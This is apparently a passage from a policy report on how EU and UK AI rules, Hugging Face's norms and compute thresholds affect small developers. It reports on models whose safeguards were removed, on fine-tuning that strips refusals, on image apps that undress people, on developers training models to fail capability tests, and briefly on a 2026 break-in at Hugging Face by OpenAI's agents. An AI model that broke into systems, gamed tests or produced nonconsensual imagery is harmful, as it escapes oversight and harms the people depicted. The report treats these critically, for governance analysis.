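| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750, and not an SME | At most €150 million | At most €129 million |

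To be an SME, a company must meet the staff limit and either of the two financial limits. Under the recommendation, its totals also include some or all of the staff and turnover of companies that hold large stakes in it, so a twelve-person subsidiary of a multinational is not an SME.

The relief differs between the two groups:

| Measure | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes, since the amendment |
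| Quality management in proportion to the organisation's size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified versions of some quality management elements | Yes, if the firm has no partner or linked enterprises | No |
| Maximum fine set by the lower of two limits | Yes | Yes, except for banned practices |
| Priority access to the AI Office's sandbox | Yes | Yes |

The third measure is the most important change for Case B. Only microenterprises could use it before, and the firm's twelve employees make it too large to be one. It now qualifies unless another company holds a large enough stake, generally 25% or more, to count as a partner. But the Commission still has to issue guidelines on which elements a firm can simplify. The amendment sets no deadline for the guidelines or the documentation form, so the firm may be entitled to lighter paperwork before it knows what that paperwork involves.

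For breaches of the high-risk duties, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the maximum for an SME is whichever is lower. If the hiring firm has a turnover of €1.5 million, its maximum fine is €45,000. Read literally, this rule sets a maximum of zero for a start-up with no turnover in the previous year, though authorities could still take its product off the market. The Act does not lower the limit for small providers of general-purpose models, whose maximum remains €15 million.

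A sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company develops and tests a system under a plan agreed with the authorities. A firm that follows the plan in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, which could help a small developer more than a shorter form would. Each member state must have at least one sandbox, alone or with others, by 2 August 2027, only four months before the hiring duties start. The AI Office may open its own sandbox, but it would mainly cover systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model generally couldn't join, so its priority there would rarely help.

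White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the result as a more proportionate way to show compliance that leaves many substantive requirements in place. This is mostly the right design. Small companies must still run the tests, because a biased ranking does the same harm whoever made it, but they can describe them more briefly. Extending the form to companies with up to 749 employees is harder to justify by what they can afford. The official reason is mainly to spare growing companies a sudden jump in paperwork when they stop being SMEs.

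### Individuals and universities

The relief is for enterprises, which the 2003 recommendation defines as entities engaged in an economic activity, whatever their legal form, including self-employed people. A freelancer who sells a hiring tool is therefore a microenterprise and gets the same relief as a small company.

A hobbyist with no economic activity isn't an enterprise. This usually doesn't matter, because someone who isn't acting commercially isn't placing a system on the market. But a person can also become a provider by "putting into service" a system, which means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use or using it themselves for its intended purpose. That definition doesn't mention commercial activity. Suppose a volunteer builds a free tool that ranks job applicants for a local charity. On a literal reading, the volunteer has all the high-risk duties from December 2027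 and no right to the simplified form, a result lawmakers presumably didn't intend.

University laboratories have even less access to this relief. A four-person laboratory is normally part of its university, which may employ 6,000 people and so exceed even the mid-cap limit. Under the recommendation, an enterprise also generally can't be an SME if public bodies control 25% or more of it. The laboratory therefore can't use the short form, which is open to a company with 700 employees and €140 million in turnover. A company started by the researchers can qualify, even if the university owns more than 25% of it, under an exception for university investors that don't control the company.

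Most academic work doesn't need the relief, because the Act doesn't cover research and testing before a release, except for testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory can use old CVs to study models that rank applicants without any of these duties. The duties would apply if the university used the model to choose its own staff or students. The university lab in Case C has no high-risk duties to simplify, but if an amendment brought genome models into the high-risk class, the present size rules would not help a small academic group.

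### What compliance might cost

The available estimates come from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, and they differ mainly on who would have to pay for what. None measures what firms have spent to comply with the final high-risk rules, which haven't started to apply.

The European Commission paid for the most detailed estimate of compliance costs, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, by Renda and colleagues at the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They estimated how long each task would take and multiplied the time by typical wages. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, meeting the requirements for data, documentation, information, human oversight and accuracy would cost about €29,300, or 17% of the development cost. A company without a quality management system would also have to set one up, for €193,000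 to €330,000, and maintain it for about €71,400 a year.

The Commission's impact assessment, which drew on this study, used much lower numbers. It put the supplier's costs at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system of the same price, with another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It listed human oversight separately, as a cost of €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the system's users.

Mueller's estimates in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* were far more alarming: a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, and the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The paper was published by the Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation takes money from large technology companies. The €400,000 figure is almost exactly the upper estimate for a new quality management system plus one year of maintenance. Laurer,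 Renda and Yeung of CEPS replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* that most AI systems wouldn't be high-risk and that the 17% applied only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work.

Their reply is convincing about the economy as a whole, but it is little help to the firm in Case B. The firm's only product is high-risk, and a twelve-person company may well have no formal quality management system. At the study's prices, setting one up would cost 13% to 22% of the firm's annual turnover of €1.5 million, while the system-specific requirements would cost about 2%. Those prices probably overstate the cost for a firm this small, because the final Act lets it scale the quality management system to its size. Even so, simplified quality management would help the firm most, because it could save much of the larger cost, whereas a shorter documentation form saves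 only part of the 2%.

Small firms' representatives also have a financial interest in the answer. ACT, a trade group partly funded by Apple, reports in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that its members considered the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. ACT welcomes the amendment for addressing several of their concerns. Its members' preferences are not evidence of what compliance costs.

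### Banned image tools

Two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, and neither exempts small developers. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

A general image model doesn't break either ban just because it could produce such material. If that isn't the system's purpose, the European Union bans a provider from supplying the system only when its safeguards are inadequate and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification".

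The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards must follow current good practice and demonstrably work. A small company that fine-tunes an image model and publishes it without the original filter could therefore break the ban by accident. The ban comes close to requiring companies to recheck safeguards after fine-tuning, which the rules on general-purpose models don't require of small modifiers.

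Safeguards matter much less for a tool built to undress real people, because its purpose is enough to ban it unless it can reliably collect and prove the consent of the person depicted. The adapter in Case D is harder to classify because it reproduces a woman's face, but its description may not state a sexual purpose. These bans don't prohibit reproducing a likeness alone, but using the adapter with a base model that readily produces nudity makes it easy to create fake nude images of her. Loading a finished adapter takes a few clicks, which hardly seems a "significant technical modification", but the law doesn't settle whether its uploader, the base model's developer or both would be responsible.

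The ban may also not cover the uploader, for reasons unrelated to safeguards. An adapter may not be an "AI system" on its own, and someone who uploads it for free may not be acting commercially. A person who downloads it and makes images for private purposes isn't a deployer under the Act. National criminal law may cover both people, and the amendment doesn't prevent that.

The ban has no size exemption, but the maximum fine can still be very small for the people most likely to break it. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover, and an SME again gets the lower of the two. If the uploader runs a small business that earns €20,000 a year from adapters, the limit is €1,400. An individual who isn't running a business has no turnover-based limit, so the theoretical maximum is €35 million.

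### The UK offence

The UK's rule is a criminal offence, which fits small adapters better. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so an adapter clearly qualifies even without an interface or a base model. The offence also covers non-commercial activity. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, both for an individual with one graphics card and for a company director who consents to the offence.

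The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for, so it doesn't cover an ordinary image model that an offender misuses. A Home Office factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers in general. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered a webpage linking to models of 128 named victims. Such models were legal in the UK, although the images they produced were illegal.

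The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the offence takes effect only on a date ministers appoint. In late August, the official text still marked it as prospective, meaning not yet in force. A separate new offence covers tools for making fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it in October.

These laws also limit what anyone can ask a small developer to test. Trying to produce child abuse images is normally a crime, even to test whether a model can make them. The UK government is creating a power to authorise particular organisations to do such testing, and the EU ban allows it where national law provides a defence. A hobbyist with an image model should not attempt such tests, but can remove nudity and pictures of children from the training data, keep the base model's filters and leave direct testing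 to an authorised organisation.

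## Documentation, licences and access rules on Hugging Face

An uploader whose image adapter falls outside the EU's ban still has to accept Hugging Face's terms. Nvidia's chief executive says in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that more than 18 million people use the platform. Most small developers will deal with its rules far more often than with any statute. The binding rules are short and mostly about content. Nearly everything on documentation, including the model card, is a recommendation, and uploaders follow these recommendations very unevenly.

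### What an upload can leave out

A model card on Hugging Face is a text file called README.md, which the site displays on the model's page. It opens with metadata, labelled fields that software can read, and continues with ordinary text. According to Hugging Face's current instructions, *Model Cards*, a card should describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, how the developer trained it and on which datasets, and how it scored in tests. But Hugging Face also tells developers, in *Building a model card*, that they can publish a model without one.

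| Item | What it does | Can an upload omit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the card | Explains the model to people | Yes |
| Licence field | Shows the terms and lets people filter by them | Yes |
| Base model field | Links the model to its parent | Yes |
| Datasets field | Links to the training data, if the platform hosts it | Yes |
| Evaluation results | Show test scores, with an optional link to their source | Yes |
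| "Not for all audiences" tag | Puts a click-through warning in front of the page | Yes, but staff can add it |
| Gating | Makes people share contact details before downloading | Yes, it is off by default |
| Steps against abuse material | Reduce the risk that people use the upload to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material | No |
| Obeying the content bans | Keeps out, for example, sexual content made without consent | No |

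The last two rows come from the content policy, as captured in August 2026 by ConductAtlas, which archives platforms' terms. Hugging Face asks uploaders to take "appropriate steps" against abuse material, but a developer of a recipe adapter presumably doesn't need to take any. A developer can therefore publish a page with no text and still comply with every binding rule.

Few pages are completely blank, because many training libraries add metadata to the card during the upload. If the developer names a base model, the site also works out whether the new model is an adapter, a merge, a quantization or a full fine-tune.

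### From nine sections to a README

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their form had nine sections, and they mainly wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people. One of their example cards gave a smile detector's error rates by age and gender. Liang, Rajani and colleagues explain in *What's documented in AI?* (2024) that model cards drew on nutrition labels and the datasheets for electronic components.

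Hugging Face adopted the model card proposal in a much looser form. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the site labels each model's README "Model Card", whatever it contains. The company's template keeps sections on intended use, limitations and evaluation, and adds others, such as carbon emissions, but reduces results for separate groups to part of the evaluation section. Liang and colleagues found that developers who report results tend to give only overall results for the whole test set.

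The template also has a line for the parent model, which is very important for adapters. The 2019 form suited developers who had trained a model themselves and knew its history, but a hobbyist adapting a downloaded base model knows only what the upstream developer has published about it.

In its *Model Card Guidebook*, Hugging Face hopes that a single model card can serve developers, students, policymakers and the people a model affects, but admits that this is difficult.

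### What uploaders write

The largest study of what model cards contain is now fairly old. Liang and colleagues examined 74,970 model repositories that were on the platform in October 2022 and found cards in 32,111 of them, or 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card had.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
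|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A keyword search can miss sections with unusual wording and count sections with almost no content, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Still, the pattern is clear enough that developers documented how they trained a model much more often than how well it worked or where it failed.

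Training and environmental impact were also the only two sections that became more common over time. Software generated about 85% of the environmental sections from a fixed template. This suggests that a host can most easily raise completion rates for facts that software already records, which do not include a model's limitations.

By 2025, more models had cards. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of the models in their data. The median card had 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. The longest had about 2.8 million words, presumably by accident, which helps explain why the mean was as high as 436 words.

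Models with a declared parent almost always have a card, but it is on average about half as long as the parent's. An adapter's card may only need to cover the changes, so a shorter card isn't a fault in itself. It is more worrying that about 30% of derivative models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Hugging Face's training software inserts a notice with instructions to proofread and complete the card, then delete the notice. If the notice is still there, the developer probably hasn't proofread or completed the card.

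References to a parent model's card also become less useful as chains of derived models get longer. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations away from the original. Someone who downloads one of these has to read at least three cards to learn its full history, and a gap in an intermediate card leaves part of that history missing.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports more encouraging results. In its sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, over 90% covered evaluation metrics and roughly 60% covered uses outside the model's intended scope. Some of the improvement since 2022 may be real, but a sample of 100 chosen to span different kinds of model is weak evidence about the typical upload. A card can also report accuracy without giving any information about safety.

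### Licences that change between parent and child

Laufer and colleagues also compared the licences of parent and child models, which differed in about 48,000 pairs (15%). They ordered the 20 most common licences to best fit these changes, and 84% of the changes followed that order. The order begins mostly with restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, and ends mostly with permissive licences and "copyleft" ones, which require derivatives to keep the same terms.

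Gemma's licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots. Gemma derivatives that change licence most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such provisions. The original terms still apply, so a firm that builds a product on one of these derivatives could break Google's licence without having seen it.

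Some of the 48,000 changes are probably legitimate, since some licences let people release modified versions under other terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. A simpler explanation is that uploaders pick a familiar name from the site's drop-down menu. The data can't show which explanation is right, but either way, restrictions on harmful use are among the terms most likely to disappear. The study also can't have measured very well how often uploaders fail to give a derivative any licence label.

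A host could catch many of these cases with little effort. The licence and base model are machine-readable fields, so a program could warn uploaders before a model goes online if their chosen licence conflicts with the base model's terms.

### A card for the recipe adapter

The hobbyist in Case A could write an adequate card that fits on one screen. The details below are invented, including the test results.

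| Line | Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | example-lab/chat-8b | The hobbyist adds it |
| Type | Adapter | The site infers it from the base model field |
| Licence | The base model's licence, with a link | Inherited |
| General limits | "See the base model's card." | Inherited |
| Purpose | Suggests recipes and substitute ingredients to home cooks, in English | The hobbyist adds it |
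| Not for | Allergy advice, medical diets or home canning | The hobbyist adds it |
| Data | 25,000 recipes from two cookery sites, with permission; no AI-written text | The hobbyist adds it |
| Training | LoRA, three passes over 10 million tokens | Software can fill it in |
| Safety test | Refused 83 of 100 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 61 after | The hobbyist adds it |
| Known problem | Cooking times for chicken are sometimes too short | The hobbyist adds it |
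| Not tested | Other languages and long conversations | The hobbyist adds it |

The line most likely to mislead in a fine-tuned model's card is the one that refers readers to the original model's card for general limits. If the original card reports a high refusal rate, fine-tuning may have made that figure wrong. A hobbyist can carry over the original's licence or its warning about outdated knowledge, but can't assume its safety results still hold.

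Writing the card takes little time. A Hugging Face employee who worked with Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 models. Each card was roughly 600 words long and took about 40 minutes. The recipe card is much shorter, and its author doesn't have to look up how someone else trained the model. Most of the effort goes into the safety test.

### Whether anyone acts on a card

Those 42 cards were part of the only experiment that seems to bear on how documentation affects users. Liang and colleagues added them to fairly popular models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. They did this in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, with 92 similar models as a control group.

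In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group didn't change significantly. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group, so the cards had no visible effect. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because the holiday fell within the three weeks after both uploads, and the purpose of a control group is to account for such shared influences.

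Even the better result concerns only popularity. It gives developers a selfish reason to write a card, which is useful, but nobody measured whether users read the limitations or avoided the uses that a card warned against. The high share of downloads that go to models with cards doesn't show this either, since well-resourced developers tend to produce both good models and good cards. The case for documentation as a safety measure therefore rests mostly on the common-sense point that a firm needs information about a model to check it before building it into a product.

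### What gating can do

Gating gives a developer some control over who downloads a model. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must share their username and email address with the developer, who can add further questions. Members of an organisation must each apply individually. Developers can also review requests by hand. Meta does this for its Llama models and warns on its *Hugging Face* page that a review can take a few days.

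An email address doesn't prove who someone is, and users can easily break promises they make in an access form. Gating also applies to only one page on the site, so someone who has downloaded the files can fine-tune them and upload the result to a new page, which is ungated by default. If the licence forbids this, the original developer can complain, but only after noticing the upload.

Manual review of access requests is still worth considering for the genome model in Case C. A lab that expects a few hundred requests from biologists can check institutional addresses, ask about the purpose, and later contact everyone who has a copy if it discovers a problem. Review takes staff time and delays honest researchers, and it stops being practical if the model becomes popular. For the recipe adapter, it would inconvenience users without any benefit.

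Gating can also serve purposes that have little to do with safety. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that one developer on the platform makes users accept conditions before they download a model whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. Accepting the conditions hardly makes the model safer, although it may make the developer feel better protected.

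### Reports, removals and what stays up

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without explicit consent, and models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, among other things. Much of this is based on consent, which *Announcing our new Community Policy*, by Hugging Face, applies both to what users see and to how people are represented. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, Hugging Face also reserves the right to act on new kinds of content that the policy doesn't list.

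Anyone can report a model from a menu on its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the person chooses a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes a description, and the site then opens a public discussion. This works well for a missing licence, but much less well for a woman who has found a sexual deepfake model of herself, because her complaint draws attention to the file. Staff also act on private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member called no-mad told the owners of an app that the company had flagged the app after a private report and would reinstate it once they had cleaned up its gallery.

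Hugging Face's mildest response is to ask for changes. Staff can also lower a model's ranking, add the audience warning, remove the files or suspend the account, according to the policy text that ConductAtlas quotes. A developer who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. The system is fairly forgiving for small developers because they can usually resolve an honest mistake with an edit.

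The weak point is enforcement, because the company misses or tolerates a lot. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags advertising the removal of safeguards. In October, Hugging Face took down one that its developer had labelled for offensive cyberattacks, but left up other unrestricted models from the same account and several from other accounts that also advertised offensive uses. The company didn't answer questions about why it treated them differently. Removing a model's refusals doesn't in itself break the policy, so the company has to decide which of these models do, but it seems to decide inconsistently.

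The evidence on sexual images is worse, and it mostly concerns Spaces, which are apps that people can run on Hugging Face's site without downloading anything. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the watchdog group AI Forensics tested the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces with one simple request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. In a separate check of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of moderating their outputs.

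The group also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content, and examined the requests they received. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, and 83% of those, or about 60% of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor. These figures describe image-editing apps, so they don't apply directly to adapters of a particular person, but they make it hard to believe that the demand for such tools is innocent.

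Two days after the findings appeared, Senator Maggie Hassan sent Hugging Face questions in a letter that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. According to the letter, the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards, but said it couldn't technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. On 5 August, AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. The two positions are compatible, because testing each popular app once is much less work than checking every picture that every app generates, and it would have caught the seven.

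### Other hosts and outside pressure

*Deepfakes on Demand* found most of its real-person models on Civitai, which banned all such models in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. By July, many of them had moved to Hugging Face, so the ban had partly shifted the moderation problem there. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an archive of Civitai models with links to copies on Hugging Face.

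Case D shows how much the wording of a rule matters. Civitai's ban covers the adapter because it depicts a real person, and a moderator needs to know nothing else. Hugging Face bans nonconsensual sexual content, but a likeness adapter produces such content only if someone asks for it, so an uploader who describes the adapter blandly can argue that it is harmless.

GitHub, the largest host of software code, has a rule between the two. It forbids projects that encourage or suggest making sexual images of people without their consent, and it judges a project in context, including its configuration and marketing. A moderator who looks only at a file can miss its purpose. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model of a young actress that had a neutral filename but was stored in a folder with many models that were clearly for pornography.

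Civitai's ban is the easiest to enforce, but it also blocks satire and adapters that people make of themselves. Judging context is fairer, but a person has to review every report, which is hard when thousands of models arrive each day.

Hugging Face also changed its rules in response to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which warned the company that Australians were using models from its platform to make child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children. Hugging Face then added the duty to take steps before uploading. This contractual duty applies to all account holders, including a small developer in Brazil. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and doesn't act, it risks penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The new duty doesn't cover sexual images of adults, and the tests of July 2026 suggest that the company's older ban on those still had little effect.

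### How well the norms work as regulation

These norms burden small developers about as little as regulation can. They also avoid some of the problems that make the AI Act hard to apply. Hugging Face can remove a file without having to decide whether an adapter is a "system" or whether an anonymous uploader is acting commercially. The same terms apply to every uploader, from Meta to a teenager, which seems right for content bans.

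Of the documentation norms, the base model field probably gives the most benefit for the effort. If someone finds a serious flaw in a popular base model, anyone can use the field to list the declared derivatives and warn their developers. An adapter's configuration file normally names its base model already, so Hugging Face could make the field compulsory for adapters with almost no extra work for uploaders.

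Requiring free text would work less well. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Test Gated*, a page for trying out site features, has the proper headings but repeatedly says "More information needed" beneath them. A program can check that a limitations section exists, and perhaps that it isn't copied from the template, but it can't determine whether the developer looked for any limitations. If Hugging Face required every section, many more cards would probably be complete, but only a few more would be informative.

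Hugging Face can also change these norms by changing its policy. According to ConductAtlas, users accept a new version of the content policy if they keep using the site for ten days after it appears. Huang has promised that the platform will remain open to models from every developer once Nvidia owns it, but Nvidia could still tighten or relax the rules on model cards, gating and removals without consulting the small developers who depend on them.

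## Thresholds based on compute or capability

Hugging Face can apply its content bans to every uploader because obeying them usually costs nothing. Applying expensive duties to every developer, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, would work badly. A legislature that wants only some developers to run such tests normally sets a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of threshold, each with a counterpart in older law.

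| Kind | What it measures | Counterpart in older law | When the number is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff or revenue | US firms with at most 10 employees can skip some injury records | Before training |
| Cost | Training compute or money | US factories need an air permit above 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Test results | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
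| Impact | Users | The EU has extra rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

The choice of threshold depends partly on the law's aim. A staff limit suits a law meant to protect start-ups, while test results suit one meant to prevent misuse. It also depends on when the obligation applies, because a rule about choosing training data can't rely on a number that nobody knows until after the release. It also matters whether outsiders can check the number. Bommasani and colleagues point to New York, where an earlier AI policy let firms decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few visibly complied.

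An impact threshold would exempt nearly all small developers, because few models get many downloads. But it takes effect only after a model has spread, and nobody can recall open weights. It could work for incident reporting, but hardly for tests required before release. A threshold for those tests has to be based on the developer or the model, and a model threshold can use either compute or capability.

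### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for compute thresholds. They argue that models trained with more compute tend to have a lower loss (the error they make when predicting text), that models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more damage, partly because people use them more widely. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

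Supporters of compute thresholds defend them mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and so knows in advance which duties will apply. A company that rents out chips can confirm the amount without seeing the data or the model. Cheating is also hard, because a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods gets a worse model. Under a capability threshold, a developer can train the model to fail the test.

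Training runs that use more compute also cost more. At $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, a price Heim and Koessler call optimistic, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million. A high threshold therefore exempts small developers without anyone having to define "small". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning the largest models, about 20 million times the compute the recipe adapter takes.

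Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would get further scrutiny, including capability tests, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic but reach much the same conclusion.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. To measure this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability $C_m$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D_b$:

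$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and $\alpha_b$ sets its steepness for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this equation to 1,324 scores lets the researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. From these comparisons, they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

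Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold from a 2024 study, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today will cost 10^23 after

$$t = \frac{\ln(10^{26}/10^{23})}{\ln g} = \frac{6.9}{\ln g} \text{ years.}$$

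| Yearly gain | Years until 10^23 is enough | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10.0 | End of 2036 |
| 3× | 6.3 | Spring 2033 |
| 6× | 3.9 | Autumn 2030 |

If the cost of the $70 million training run fell sixfold a year, it would be $70,000 by autumn 2030. If chips also keep delivering 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, the rate given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the run would cost about $25,000, which a twelve-person firm could afford.

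For this calculation to be right, the rate has to stay constant for four years, although AI systems that do research could raise it and a shortage of new ideas could lower it. The rate is an average over many benchmarks, but it has to hold for the capability in question. It also has to hold for small training runs, and small developers have to learn the methods, which large companies often keep secret. The last two conditions are probably the least likely to be met, so 2030 is best treated as an early estimate for small developers.

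Compute is already a poor guide to the capability of large companies' models. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some of them much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that the very largest models may have used more. Even so, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own now misses some of the most capable models in the world, which it was meant to cover. McCandlish cited the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an incident that such a threshold had left outside regulation.

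Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations for large developers. The venture capitalist David Sacks objects that a bill with this threshold would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). His concern about the number is reasonable, since falling chip prices would reduce the cost of a $7 million training run to about $500,000 over ten years. Whether the bill would cover those start-ups also depends on how it defines a large developer.

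The dispute reflects a dilemma that Heim and Koessler describe. Better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because the same capability now takes less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because more small developers cross it. The choice depends on what the threshold is meant to mark. A threshold for a fixed level of capability should fall to about a sixth of its level each year, while one that tracks the frontier should rise about fivefold a year, the rate at which compute for the largest models has grown according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If both started at the same number, they would differ by a factor of about 30 after one year and 900 after two.

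For small developers, a rising threshold is usually better than a fixed one. By the time a small firm can train a model with today's frontier capability from scratch, larger developers will very likely have released open models that have it, so the firm's model will add little risk. This argument fails if the larger developers deliberately withheld the capability.

Regulators could also adjust for efficiency directly. "Effective compute" is the compute a model would have needed with older methods, but Heim and Koessler advise against using it in law because there is no agreed way to measure it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the large companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the loss after the first and largest round of training. A low loss reveals an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. But Kaplan (2026) replies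 for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. Losses on English text and DNA also can't be compared, so a common loss limit wouldn't help with Case C.

### What a compute count leaves out

Heim and Koessler would exclude fine-tuning from the compute total, which is the omission that matters most to small developers. They argue that fine-tuning adds little to the total and that measuring compute again for every modified version would be extremely burdensome. They also accept that fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

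In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They chose that figure because fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original compute measurably improves a language model's general performance, by about 2%. The EU sets the same kind of threshold at one-third. The recipe adapter uses about 0.0002%, so both rules would miss it even if the fine-tuning caused the model to lose its refusals of harmful requests.

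Compute thresholds also leave out the computation that a model uses to answer a question. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem before it answers and does better the longer it works. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at maths and code, but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer can make up for training with about 100 times less compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^26, within limits. This would be far too expensive for a company with a million users, but one person could afford it for a single question. If the weights are open, the person who runs the model decides how much computation each answer uses,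 so the developer can't report that amount even if a law requires it.

Part of the difficulty is deciding how to count compute. Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work counts twice. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops held in 2023, expected developers to interpret such questions creatively if strict duties depended on the answers. They compare this to the rule that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. A start-up just under a threshold might have reason to do something similar, though a hobbyist far below it would not.

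Compute thresholds are based on correlations observed mainly in general-purpose models. Toner and Fist left open whether these correlations hold for narrow models, such as the protein-folding model AlphaFold.

### The lower threshold for biological models

In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Developers of models above either threshold had to notify the government, report how they protected the weights and share the results of their safety tests. As of July 2024, no model had officially reached the general threshold, but one had reached the biological threshold, according to an outside estimate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

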